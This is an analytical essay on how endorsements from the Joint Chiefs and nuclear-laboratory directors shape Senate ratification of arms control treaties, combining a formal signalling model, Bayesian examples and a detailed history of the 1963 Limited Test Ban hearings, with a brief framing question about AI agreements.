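# Military and weapons-laboratory endorsements in Senate votes on arms control treaties, and who could play that part for an AI agreement

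## Who testifies on a treaty, and what the Senate asks them

An arms control treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits the weapons they may build, test or deploy. In the United States, the president negotiates and signs such a treaty but cannot ratify it until the Senate approves it, or in the Constitution's terms, gives its "advice and consent". Few senators know much about warhead physics or nuclear war planning, so before they vote they hear from people who do: the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior officers of the armed services), the commander of the nuclear forces, and the directors of the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Presidents since Kennedy have worked hard for these people's support and have sometimes agreed to weapons programmes in return. It is harder to establish whether that support changed any votes. An international agreement on artificial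 intelligence would face the same Senate if a president submitted it as a treaty, and it is not obvious who could speak to senators about AI with the authority that the chiefs have on missiles.

### Two thirds of the Senate

The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to agree to a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president nearly always needs votes from the other party. The pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two thirds, often has no political reason to help the president.

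The Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, to which senators can attach reservations, understandings and other conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, attaching a reservation takes a simple majority, while the final vote takes two thirds. Rynearson, who drafted legislation for the Senate, reasons that because the Senate may withhold consent for any reason, it may also set conditions for giving it. The president may still decline to ratify after the Senate has consented. The difference between the thresholds is useful to expert witnesses. If a general names a condition at a hearing, a simple majority can add it to the resolution, which may make the treaty easier to accept for the last few senators needed to reach two thirds.

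Three committees prepare the vote. The Foreign Relations Committee has jurisdiction over treaties, and its chairman can delay a treaty for years. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (Medalia, 2001), President Clinton submitted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1997. Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, told him it ranked very low among the committee's priorities, and in July 1999 Helms turned down a request for hearings from all 45 Democratic senators. When the treaty reached the floor that October, the Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings and Foreign Relations held one.

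The Armed Services Committee oversees the armed forces and the nuclear weapons programme but does not control the treaty itself. Its members already know the military witnesses from budget hearings and confirmations. The Intelligence Committee looks at monitoring, the collection of evidence about what the other party does, and takes most of its testimony in closed session. Verification is the separate judgement of whether that evidence amounts to a breach of the treaty, and it depends on policy as well as sensors. Ten days before the 1999 vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, the kind of finding that senators cannot check for themselves.

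### The Joint Chiefs of Staff

Eight officers make up the Joint Chiefs: a chairman, a vice chairman, the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, and the chief of the National Guard Bureau. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff*, the chairman outranks every other officer but has no military command over the forces. He advises the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defense, and if another chief submits a dissent, he must present it to them alongside his own advice. A weaker rule covers Congress, to which a chief may make recommendations about the Defense Department after first informing the secretary.

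So senators who want to know whether the chiefs disagree in private generally have to ask. To prepare for this, the Armed Services Committee asks every nominee the same standard questions at confirmation. At a hearing on 1 April 2025, the chairman asked Lieutenant General John D. Caine whether he would give his personal views "even if your views differ from the Administration", and Caine agreed (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nomination of Lieutenant General John D. Caine*, 2026). Caine also promised that witnesses and briefers would not suffer reprisals for their testimony. In written answers before his own confirmation, General Christopher Mahoney similarly committed to advise the president candidly, even when his advice went against the president's own views. The statute allows a chief to speak to Congress, and the promise at confirmation commits him to answer, but he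 can stay silent if no senator asks.

Unlike most senators, the chiefs know what the war plans demand, which forces the services could give up without harm, and what the services intend to buy over the next decade. They also have a stake in the outcome, because a treaty can end or protect a programme and Congress funds the services through the defence budget, which the Armed Services Committee authorises. *Milestones in Strategic Arms Control, 1945–2000* (Smith and Hall 2002) describes the Air Force as the main institution responsible for carrying out US nuclear strategy and, for that reason, the main one that arms control has limited. The colonel who wrote the book's foreword had run the Air Force staff division for arms control, and he credits his service with a powerful role in setting US negotiating positions. A chief who testifies on a treaty is therefore often judging a text that his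 own staff helped to shape, so he knows it well but is not an outside reviewer.

The chairman is not independent of the president either, who appoints him to a four-year term with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him at any time. President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown in February 2025, 16 months into his term (CBS News, *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said a president should be able to pick his adviser. Hegseth removed the head of the Navy on the same day, and in April 2026 he asked the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, to retire. He gave the House Armed Services Committee no reason for George's removal, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and said that "we all serve at the pleasure of the president." At Caine's hearing, Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said he feared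 that the 2025 dismissals were political and that other officers would take a lesson from them. CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner over what official says were leaks* counted close to two dozen senior military leaders who had been fired, had retired under pressure or had otherwise left under Hegseth by October 2026, and the Pentagon had publicly explained almost none of the departures.

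Congress has responded with notice requirements. Since December 2025, the U.S. Code has required a president who removes a chief before the end of his term to tell Congress why within five days. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), written in July, describes pending provisions from both Armed Services Committees that would require similar notices for a wider group of generals and admirals. Having to explain a removal may embarrass a president, but it does not keep the officer in his job. Senators should therefore interpret a chief's support for the president's own treaty knowing that he could lose his post for openly opposing it and runs no risk with the president who appointed him by supporting it.

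### The nuclear commander and the laboratory directors

The commander of Strategic Air Command led the nuclear forces until 1992, and the commander of Strategic Command has led them since. He is a combatant commander, an officer who commands forces in operation, and if a treaty cuts the arsenal, he must carry out the war plan with what remains. The president nominates him and can relieve him, the Senate confirms him, and the Defense Department funds his command. He knows the targets and how many weapons the plan assigns to them. The U.S. Code also requires him to complete, within 150 days of each budget, an independent assessment of how well the nuclear modernisation programmes are going and what any shortfall means for operations.

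The laboratory directors answer the narrower question of whether the warheads work. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the other components. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme and funds the laboratories. A contractor operates each laboratory and chooses its director with the department's approval. The Senate doesn't vote on the choice, but the director depends on senators for funding. Albright (2013), then director of Livermore, told the Armed Services Committee that his laboratory was responsible for helping sustain the safety, security and effectiveness of the deterrent, and in the same passage thanked the committee for its continuing support of the work.

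The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then confidence in the warheads has rested on stockpile stewardship, a programme of experiments, computer simulation and inspection that takes the place of explosive tests. Each year the three directors and the commander must turn the results into a formal judgement. The current law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lays out the steps:

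- Each official assesses the weapon types for which he is directly responsible. Every director must also set up a "red team", with experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the work.
- By 1 December he reports the results and states whether any underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem. If one is, he must identify the test and explain why nothing else would do. He must also list tests that are not necessary but might have value.
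- The secretaries of defense and energy pass every report to the president by 1 February. They may add comments but may not change the text.
- The president forwards the reports to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the officials themselves must brief the congressional defence committees by the end of the month.

The Los Alamos assessment runs to about 100 pages, and the laboratory says it takes nearly 14 months and more than 1,000 staff to produce. Congress receives the reports only in classified form. A senator on the right committee can read the directors' judgement but cannot quote it on the floor, so a director's few public sentences at a hearing matter a great deal to whichever side they favour.

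Under the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, nobody may take action against a laboratory director, or otherwise constrain him, for presenting his professional views to Congress on the safety, security, reliability or credibility of the stockpile. Congress first enacted this protection in November 1997, two months after Clinton had submitted the test ban. The original version also named the Strategic Command commander. A 2019 amendment removed his title, according to the provision's legislative history in the U.S. Code, but the law still covers members of the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments on which he sits, so the change probably made little difference. The restriction to stockpile matters is a more serious limit, because the clause protects a director who says that a warhead may not work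 without tests, but it is much less clear that it protects one who says that a treaty is a bad bargain.

Retired officials need no such protection, and they appear in every treaty debate. In July 2010, *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010) reported that ten former laboratory directors had voiced concerns about the Obama administration's policy of reusing old warhead components wherever possible, while the three serving directors told the Armed Services Committee they were comfortable with it. The serving directors had current data and were responsible for the warheads, but the administration funded their laboratories. The former directors could speak freely, but their knowledge was perhaps older and they may have been attached to the policies of their own day. Senators on either side could therefore cite people with experience running the laboratories.

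### Grades of endorsement

An endorsement here means a public statement by an expert authority that a treaty is acceptable. People who report a hearing tend to say that the chiefs "supported" or "opposed" a treaty, which loses much of what they said. Five grades are worth keeping apart:

- Full endorsement: the witness recommends the treaty as it stands.
- Conditional endorsement: the witness recommends it provided that stated programmes, funds or conditions accompany it.
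- Reluctant acceptance: the witness would have preferred a different treaty or none, but does not advise the Senate to reject this one.
- Doubt: the witness gives no verdict on the treaty but is unsure of a fact on which the case for it depends. In 1999 the three laboratory directors expressed some uncertainty about the future of the stockpile without testing, as Medalia reports.
- Opposition: the witness recommends rejection, as six former secretaries of defense did in the same week.

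Conditional endorsement and reluctant acceptance are the easiest answers to confuse, because both witnesses sound unenthusiastic. If Congress or the president could supply something that would turn the answer into a plain yes, the endorsement is conditional, and a side payment may win the witness's full support. A side payment is something of value outside the treaty, such as money for weapons, given in exchange for support. Doubt can do more damage than its mild wording suggests, because opponents need only 34 votes to block a treaty, and a hesitant senator can justify voting no by saying the experts were not sure.

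### Persuasion or cover

Senators explain their votes by citing generals, but the citations prove very little about why they voted as they did. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs may have persuaded an undecided senator that the treaty was safe. Or the senator may have already decided, out of party loyalty or his own view of Russia, and quoted the chairman as cover because voters trust officers more than politicians.

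An endorsement that gives a senator political cover can change a vote without changing anyone's mind. A senator who privately favours a treaty may not dare to vote for it unless a general has said that it is safe. The endorsement has no effect if senators quote it to justify a vote they would have cast anyway. Speeches on the Senate floor sound the same in all of these cases.

One kind of evidence that can help separate them is the date on which a senator commits himself, since testimony cannot have persuaded someone who announced his vote before hearing it. On 30 September 1999, Trent Lott, the Republican leader, proposed a vote on the test ban treaty, and the Armed Services hearings began only on 5 October. Lott opposed the treaty and had little reason to offer a vote he expected to lose, so he probably had the 34 votes he needed before the laboratory directors spoke publicly. But directors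 also talk to senators in private, and some members may have known for months what the directors would say.

Private vote counts are more reliable evidence than speeches. Party leaders and the White House keep lists of who is for, against and undecided, and where these survive, a historian can compare the lists from before and after a hearing. Changes of position are the strongest evidence, especially when a senator moves against his party soon after the testimony. Even then, the timing can mislead, because presidents tend to send their generals to testify and offer side payments in the same few weeks. A senator who changes sides after the chiefs testify may have been persuaded by them, or may have just secured money for a weapon he wanted.

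## Theory: when an expert's endorsement should change a senator's vote

A senator can learn something from an endorsement even when he knows that the president made concessions to get it. This is the main result of the formal model in *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018), which aims to explain how presidents with a reputation for softness get arms control treaties through the Senate. The expert in the model is another senator, though. Part of the argument fails for the chiefs and the laboratory directors because they hold their posts under the administration that wants the treaty.

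### Who knows what

The model has three American players: the president, the pivotal senator and an endorser, who is a legislator specialising in defence. The world can be good or bad. In the good world the adversary will keep its side of the treaty, so the United States can safely cut its forces. In the bad world the adversary will renege, or do something else that makes the cuts unsafe. The president and the endorser know which world they are in, while the pivotal senator has only a probability. Events then run as follows:

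1. The president decides how deep a cut to offer. The adversary's own concession is fixed, and it signs if the American cut reaches some minimum.
2. The endorser supports the treaty or withholds his support.
3. The pivotal senator sees the treaty and the endorser's decision, and votes.
4. If the treaty passes, the United States makes its cuts, but the adversary makes its own only in the good world. If the treaty fails, both sides keep their forces and the president pays a political cost. Senators of the other party gain something from his defeat.

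Politicians differ in how much they value military strength against everything else the country could buy. Suppose the United States spends a share m of its resources on the military and the adversary spends f. Kreps and colleagues write the value of this to a politician as

(1 − m) + γ × m / (m + f)

The first part is what remains for consumption, and the fraction m / (m + f) is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over. The weight γ (gamma) measures hawkishness, so it is higher for hawks than for doves.

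Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States spends 20% and the adversary 10%, and that the treaty commits the adversary to cut to 5%. A hawk with a γ of 1 would like the United States to spend about 17% if the adversary complies and about 22% if it cheats, so he wants a US cut only if the adversary complies. A dove with a γ of 0.6 would like about 12% in the first case and about 14% in the second, so he wants a cut either way.

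### Why a dove needs a hawk

If a president would sign the treaty in either world, the pivotal senator learns nothing from his signature. A hawkish president doesn't have this problem, because he would never have signed in the bad world, and his signature is therefore good evidence that the cuts are safe. Kreps and colleagues conclude that hawkish and moderate presidents do not need an endorser at all. (A sufficiently extreme hawk signs no treaty.)

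The endorser can help a dovish president only if the endorser would oppose unsafe cuts. Kreps and colleagues assume he would, citing research that found members of the armed services committees more hawkish than other members of Congress. Under this assumption, his endorsement means that the treaty is safe. His silence is harder to interpret, because a hawk may also withhold support from a safe treaty that cuts more deeply than he likes.

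So a dovish president facing a hawkish endorser can propose shallow cuts, win the endorsement and be sure of ratification, or he can propose deeper cuts without it and risk defeat. That risk cannot be zero, because if the pivotal senator always approved deeper cuts without an endorsement, the president would propose them even when they were unsafe. To deter him, the senator has to reject some treaties that are in fact safe.

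### Paying for the endorsement in the open

The president's other option is to offer the endorser a side payment. The smallest one the endorser would accept leaves him as well off with the treaty as without it. It has to make up for his dislike of the deeper cuts and, if he belongs to the other party, for the benefit he would have had from the president's defeat. In the bad world he would also face a stronger adversary, so he always requires a larger side payment for the same cuts there, as Kreps and colleagues prove in their formal appendix.

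Suppose the endorser would support a safe treaty in exchange for $5 billion of new weapons, but an unsafe one only for $20 billion. If his colleagues see him accept $8 billion, they can conclude that the treaty is safe, because he would have refused that sum for an unsafe one. If the president instead offers $25 billion, they should reject the treaty. The endorser would accept that much whether or not the treaty was safe, and a president with a safe treaty would have no reason to offer it.

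The president has reason to pay the expert rather than the pivotal senator, because the senator does not know whether the treaty is safe. The president would therefore have to offer the senator more than a president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to pay. The expert already knows whether it is safe, so the payment only has to overcome his own objections. The resulting treaty has the cuts that someone halfway between the president and the expert in hawkishness would have chosen. If the expert is very hawkish or very partisan, the president may prefer to pay nothing and risk losing the vote.

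Kreps and colleagues expect the payment to be military spending that the treaty does not restrict, because an endorser who accepted a favour unrelated to defence could hardly claim to be judging national security. Senator Sam Nunn's demand for a larger defence budget in 1979 fits this, as does the money for nuclear modernisation that President Obama offered in 2010 while courting Senators Jon Kyl and Bob Corker.

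The result depends on some demanding conditions:

- The other senators must see the whole payment. Kreps and colleagues assume this and say that their cases bear it out.
- They must also know roughly what the endorser would charge in each world. This looks like the weakest point in practice, since a price of $15 billion might come from an unsafe treaty or from a senator with an expensive shipyard at home.
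- The pivotal senator must not gain from the payment himself. If he does, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, the president may be able to buy his vote even in the bad world. Weapons contracts spread across many states, so this will often be a live possibility.

### When the president appoints the expert

The Joint Chiefs do not appear in the model. Kreps and colleagues call the chiefs' backing necessary for ratification but not always sufficient, and note that presidents can often appoint like-minded officers. They study only what presidents concede beyond what the chiefs have already received.

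Saunders, one of the three, had earlier given officers a larger role in *War and the Inner Circle* (2015). She argues there that other politicians take cues from military leaders, looking to them for information or political cover. She expects criticism from top officers to be especially damaging, particularly if they seem close to the president, and support from the other party's leaders to help most. She was writing about decisions to use force and reasoned from research on how voters respond to surprising statements, so her argument is a hypothesis when applied to treaties.

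If the endorser is an officer appointed by the president and exactly as dovish as him, the officer will also accept cuts in the bad world, and senators learn nothing from his endorsement that they hadn't learned from the president's signature. But presidents have reasons to appoint people who disagree with them. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who weighs an adviser's political alignment against his knowledge, and who sometimes does better to exclude the aligned adviser so that the informed one stays truthful. A president may also inherit a chairman from his predecessor, and that chairman should be a more convincing witness than one the president chose.

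The officer's job also influences his endorsement, because keeping it works like a side payment of the same size whether the treaty is safe or unsafe. If he values his post more than the smallest payment that would get him to endorse an unsafe treaty, he will endorse the treaty either way. Senators cannot infer anything from the size of this payment, because nobody offered it openly and they do not know how much it influenced him.

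Kartal and Tremewan (2018), in *An offer you can refuse*, compared open and hidden payments to advisers in an experiment with students in Vienna. An adviser who knew which of two options was right recommended one to a decision maker, who then chose. The adviser could take extra money, but then he had to recommend a particular option whether or not it was right. In theory, every adviser takes the payment when it is hidden, which makes his advice worthless. In the rounds where the paid recommendation was wrong, decision makers chose correctly 29.7% of the time when the payment was hidden and 46.1% when they could see whether the adviser had taken it.

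Disclosure therefore helped, although most of these choices were still wrong. About 59% of decision makers followed paid advice as readily as unpaid advice, which was their best strategy given how the advisers behaved. The improvement probably depended on the roughly one-fifth who followed only unpaid recommendations, which gave advisers a reason to turn the money down. The effect on advisers faded over the rounds, and in a pilot with different payments, disclosure had made no difference to accuracy. A senator in the Kreps model has a harder task than these students because he must judge both whether the expert took money and whether the price was too high.

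An adviser who wants to look incorruptible may avoid saying what a corrupt adviser would say, even when it is true. Durbin and Iyer (2009) show in *Corruptible Advice* that a secret payment can lead such an adviser to tell the truth, so hidden payments are not always harmful. An officer who worries about looking like the president's man might likewise be too slow to praise a safe treaty.

Side payments to the armed services complicate matters further, because the new weapons may make the treaty safer. A chief who says he can accept the treaty if Congress funds a new submarine is endorsing the two together, and may think the treaty unsafe without the submarine. Kreps and colleagues assume that either both the treaty and the payment take effect or neither does. In practice, Congress funds weapons year by year, so a senator who relies on a conditional endorsement is also counting on future budgets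 to fund the weapons.

All of this makes an appointed officer less credible than the senator in the model, but his service's interests may make him more credible. The political scientist Randall Calvert argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser carries information that a neutral adviser cannot supply, and *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this argument to foreign policy. An Air Force general who endorses the loss of his own missiles speaks against his service's interest. If the same treaty package brings the Air Force a new bomber, his endorsement is much less surprising.

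### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a treaty is safe after an expert has given an opinion on it. The calculation uses the senator's initial belief that the treaty is safe and the rates at which the expert endorses safe and unsafe treaties. The figures here are illustrative and not based on data.

A senator thinks a treaty is 60% likely to be safe and will vote for it only if that rises to at least 80%. Of 100 treaties that look like this one to him, 60 would be safe and 40 unsafe. A sceptical expert endorses 90% of the safe ones (54) and 20% of the unsafe ones (8). Of the 62 treaties the expert endorses, 87% are safe, so the senator votes yes. A loyal appointee endorses 95% of the safe treaties (57) and 70% of the unsafe ones (28). Only 67% of the 85 treaties the appointee endorses are safe, so the senator still votes no.

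The table adds a hardliner, who endorses half of the safe treaties and almost none of the unsafe ones.

| Expert | Endorses if safe | Endorses if unsafe | Belief after praise | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 50% | 2% | 97% | 43% |
| Sceptic | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |
| Loyal appointee | 95% | 70% | 67% | 20% |

An expert's rare answer carries more information than his common one. The hardliner's praise is nearly conclusive, but his refusal means much less because he refuses so many safe treaties. The loyal appointee dissents on only 15 treaties in 100. His dissent lowers the senator's belief that a treaty is safe by 40 percentage points, while his praise raises it by only 7.

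Whether the loyal appointee changes a senator's vote depends on how sure the senator must be to vote yes. A senator who must be 80% sure would vote no whatever the appointee says. One who needs to be only 50% sure was going to vote yes, but the appointee's dissent would lose his vote. The appointee's praise wins over only senators who require between 60% and 67%, while his dissent loses all those who require between 20% and 60%. If everyone expects him to testify in favour, his silence will have much the same effect as dissent. This would explain why presidents need the chiefs' support but may still lose with it.

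One loyal appointee's endorsement is not enough to win the senator's vote, but four would raise the senator's belief to about 84%, enough for a yes, if each appointee reached his view independently. But the chiefs serve the same president and work from much the same intelligence and war plans. If one of them is wrong about a treaty, the others are probably wrong for the same reason, so the fourth endorsement should add far less than the first.

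### Polarization

Kreps and colleagues predict that polarization makes ratification harder, above all for Democratic presidents. It widens the gap in hawkishness between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator, and it gives senators of the other party more to gain from defeating him. The Senate then doubts the word of more presidents because they count as doves, winning an endorsement takes a larger payment, and only shallower cuts can pass. Some presidents will decide that the payment is too large and use executive agreements, which do not need two thirds of the Senate. An observer cannot easily tell a partisan senator from a hawkish one, because every partisan behaves exactly as some more hawkish senator without partisan motives would.

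Better testimony may not win over a senator who also gains from defeating the president, as the worked example shows. A senator who requires 80% confidence that a treaty is safe is acting as though an unsafe treaty would do four times as much harm as a safe one would do good. If defeating the president is worth half as much to him as a safe treaty, he requires 90%, and the sceptic's praise, which took him to 87%, is no longer enough. If it is worth as much to him as a safe treaty, he requires certainty, which no real witness can give him, and the president would have to offer him something directly.

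### Predictions for the treaty record

If senators do use endorsements as information, several patterns should appear in the records of particular treaties, in comparisons across treaties and in experiments:

- Testimony should change few votes when senators regard the president as a hawk. The chiefs will support his treaties too, and the votes will be lopsided, but the support will not have caused them.
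- When senators regard the president as a dove, praise from known sceptics, from the other party or from people with something to lose should win more votes than praise from his appointees.
- Open doubt from serving officials should cost a president more votes than their praise gains him, mostly among senators who were leaning towards yes.
- Side payments should grow with the depth of the cuts, with partisanship and with distrust of the adversary. Past some point a larger offer should stop working.

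The patterns would be different if senators mainly want political cover. A general's praise would then be useful as long as voters trusted generals, even if every senator knew that the general praised all the president's treaties. Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of the model because few people follow these treaties. They cite a Pew survey from December 2010, days before the Senate voted on the New START treaty with Russia, in which 83% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. When the public pays so little attention, a senator may not need much cover, though he may still worry about a future opponent's advertisements. Survey experiments can at least measure whether voters respond to military endorsements, and whether they discount those from a president's own appointees.

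The predicted harm to a treaty from a chief's public doubts will be hard to measure in Senate records, because a president who expects a chief's dissent to defeat his treaty will negotiate different terms, make concessions to win the chief's support beforehand, or never submit the treaty. The chiefs could therefore have most of their influence on treaties that presidents changed or abandoned before any senator voted.

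## The 1963 test ban: conditional support from the chiefs and divided weapons scientists

In July 1963 President Kennedy worried that the Joint Chiefs would come out against a nuclear test ban before anyone had negotiated it. He was about to send the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow for talks, and several of the chiefs disliked the idea. On 9 July he discussed this with General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, in a taped conversation released by the John F. Kennedy Library (2007). Kennedy said he did not care who testified once he had made his own case for a treaty. But if the chiefs met and formally declared a test ban a threat, he expected the news to leak while Harriman was in Moscow.

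Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. By then the Joint Chiefs of Staff had endorsed it on conditions, while the commander of the nuclear forces and one of the country's most famous weapons scientists had testified against it.

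### The chiefs' criteria

The chiefs' original terms are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), a top secret paper of 16 July, the day after the Moscow talks opened. The chiefs set six criteria for a ban that still allowed underground testing, and they doubted that the likely treaty would meet the first two. The Soviet Union had probably learned more than the United States from its earlier tests about very large bombs, missile defence and the electromagnetic pulse that might disable American missiles in their silos. The chiefs also thought it could cheat by setting off an occasional small device high over the southern hemisphere, with reasonable confidence that nobody would be able to prove it. They judged such a treaty "militarily disadvantageous", and in the national interest only if there were "overriding nonmilitary considerations".

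Four weeks later they supported ratification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August, has four criteria, most of them adapted from the July list:

| Criterion in July | What became of it in August |
|---|---|
| Giving up all but underground tests must not significantly hurt US relative strength, and the Soviet Union must not start with an important technical lead | Looser: the Soviet Union must not have or gain a significant lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty |
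| Secret Soviet tests must have no significant effect on relative strength | Slightly looser: successful cheating must have no "seriously adverse" effect |
| US underground testing must continue fast enough to ensure progress | No longer a criterion; reappears as a safeguard |
| The United States must stay ready to test in the atmosphere | No longer a criterion; reappears as a safeguard |
| Washington must treat reasonable evidence of a banned test as a violation and be willing to withdraw | Merges with the next criterion |
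| Withdrawal must be simple and quick | Stays |
| (None) | New: if the treaty does not fully meet the first two criteria, it must bring compensating advantages elsewhere |

The new criterion was the most important change because it let the chiefs support a treaty that did not meet their military requirements. Their view of the weapons had changed much less. They still thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up, though they said they had never considered such bombs important. They also believed the United States was clearly ahead in overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. They did change their minds about cheating. In July they had feared real military gains from secret tests, but in August they called the likely gains "a relatively minor factor" if adequate safeguards were in place.

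The compensating advantages were political. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk*, Taylor (1963) asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 27 July how far the treaty would reduce tension, restrain the arms race and widen the split in the Communist bloc. He hoped to finish the chiefs' study by 14 August, a date chosen to suit the expected hearings. Rusk and Harriman also met the chiefs and assured them that the treaty did not prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In their August statement, the chiefs concluded that a deeper division between Moscow and Beijing, together with restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons, would offset the technical disadvantages. Their support therefore depended on a diplomatic forecast, a subject on which they had just consulted the State Department. Their answer to the strictly military question,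 on which senators most needed their advice, was mildly negative.

Taylor's position as chairman also helped secure the service chiefs' support for the treaty. Walter Poole reports in his official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961 to 1964 that the civilian leaders counted that support among Taylor's main achievements. Kennedy had brought Taylor into the White House as his military representative before making him chairman, and the service chiefs tended to think that he represented the civilians to them. In May the White House had announced that Admiral George Anderson would leave as head of the Navy on 1 August, and that General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, would get an extension of only one year. Both men had clashed with McNamara over other matters. Anderson, for example, had criticised an aircraft that McNamara favoured when he testified in public. The announcement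 may have discouraged the chiefs from testifying against the treaty that August.

### The four safeguards

The chiefs attached four safeguards to their support. These were programmes that the United States would run by itself, within the treaty's terms:

- Underground testing: a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme to improve American weapons in every area of military significance. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing underground tests of higher yield that same month.
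- Laboratories: modern facilities and research programmes that would attract scientists to weapons work and keep them there.
- Readiness: the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The chiefs feared that Moscow might abandon the treaty abruptly and begin a full series of tests.
- Monitoring: better means of detecting violations, "within feasible and practical limits", and continued intelligence on Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

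None of these required a change to the treaty or anything from Moscow. Kimball and Boese (2003) write that the testing programme and the extra laboratory funds secured the chiefs' "grudging endorsement". They were a side payment of the kind that Kreps and colleagues expect, but the chiefs also thought that the programmes made the treaty safer. Their most serious reservation was that "euphoria" in the West would weaken the will to keep paying for defence, and a standing commitment to test and to fund the laboratories directly addressed that concern.

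The United States kept these commitments unevenly. It went on testing underground until 1992, but staying ready for atmospheric tests was expensive, and underground tests soon made that readiness less important. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, President Ford cut the readiness back to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred spending on it in 1993.

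### The witnesses

The Foreign Relations Committee held the main hearings in August, and members of the Armed Services and Atomic Energy committees took part. In the first week, Taylor, Rusk, McNamara, Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission and CIA director John McCone testified for the treaty. Time found their case convincing but noted that some senators still had doubts. McNamara overstated the chiefs' support. He told senators on 13 August that the chiefs fully agreed with the decision to seek such a treaty, according to Real Time 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*, but four weeks earlier they had told him in writing that it would be a military disadvantage.

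Senators asked each service chief whether he would have favoured the treaty if the negotiators had not already initialed it. Time's *Defense* reported their answers. General Earle Wheeler of the Army said he would probably have reached the same decision. Admiral David McDonald, who had led the Navy for less than three weeks, said that the initialing "was not a decisive element". General David Shoup of the Marines had read the text beforehand and had wanted it initialed. LeMay replied, "I would think that I would have been against it." He saw net military disadvantages and was bothered that the United States had neither an effective missile defence nor a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons. But he was willing to go along because the government had committed itself.

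The chiefs' joint position was a conditional endorsement, but LeMay's own was reluctant acceptance. He agreed with his colleagues that underground testing had to continue, but no safeguard would have given him the big bomb he wanted. His support carried less weight than a hawk's endorsement usually would, because he had also told senators that he would have advised against signing.

Senators Barry Goldwater and Strom Thurmond had drawn the admission out of him, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*. The same report gives a smaller example of how much a witness's exact words mattered. McDonald said that a very large Soviet bomb would "quite likely" knock out communications with the Polaris missile submarines. When Senator William Fulbright, the Foreign Relations chairman, questioned him, McDonald said he had answered too quickly and should have said "possibly", adding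 "but not likely".

General Thomas Power, who commanded Strategic Air Command, testified without warning McNamara in a closed session of another panel, Senator John Stennis's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee. Stennis afterwards made Power's position public. Power thought the treaty was "not in the best interests" of the country, and he had less confidence than other witnesses that the United States "can or would" keep its nuclear superiority under it. The words "or would" show that part of his objection was a prediction about American politics. The chiefs shared his fear that the country would relax, but thought the safeguards could protect against it.

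The scientists disagreed in public. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and once directed the Livermore laboratory, told senators that signing the treaty was a mistake and ratifying it would be "an enormously greater mistake". He argued mainly that the United States could not perfect a missile defence without atmospheric tests. Harold Brown, another former Livermore director and by then the Pentagon's head of research, called Teller a dear friend who was wrong about this. Lewis Strauss, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under President Eisenhower, sided with Teller and called the treaty "a clay pigeon", made for the Soviet Union to break.

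The serving directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had the most current technical knowledge. McCone wrote in his note of a planning meeting on 21 July, the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), that he expected them to protest, though less than the chiefs. He predicted this before the hearings and before the chiefs changed their position, so it is poor evidence of what either director eventually thought.

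Senator Thomas Kuchel, a California Republican, found the disagreement unhelpful. He asked Willard Libby, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, how he would decide as a senator when scientists and military leaders were on both sides. Libby answered that there was "no choice but to make up your own mind."

### The Stennis inquiry and Senator Jackson

After its inquiry, Stennis's Armed Services subcommittee voted 6 to 1 for a 25-page report against the treaty. The majority warned of "serious and perhaps formidable military disadvantages", according to The Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), a wire report from Washington. The subcommittee released its findings on 9 September, the day the floor debate began. The Foreign Relations Committee had already approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1. Stennis and Richard Russell, chairman of the full Armed Services Committee, opposed ratification.

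A senator who wanted to vote no could cite such a report as an official finding by colleagues who specialised in defence. The inquiry also gave Power a sympathetic audience. On 11 September, in an exchange from the Congressional Record included in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Fulbright told the Senate that every witness before his own committee except Teller had accepted the treaty's risks. His count seems inconsistent with Strauss's testimony, and it left out Power, who had spoken to the other panel.

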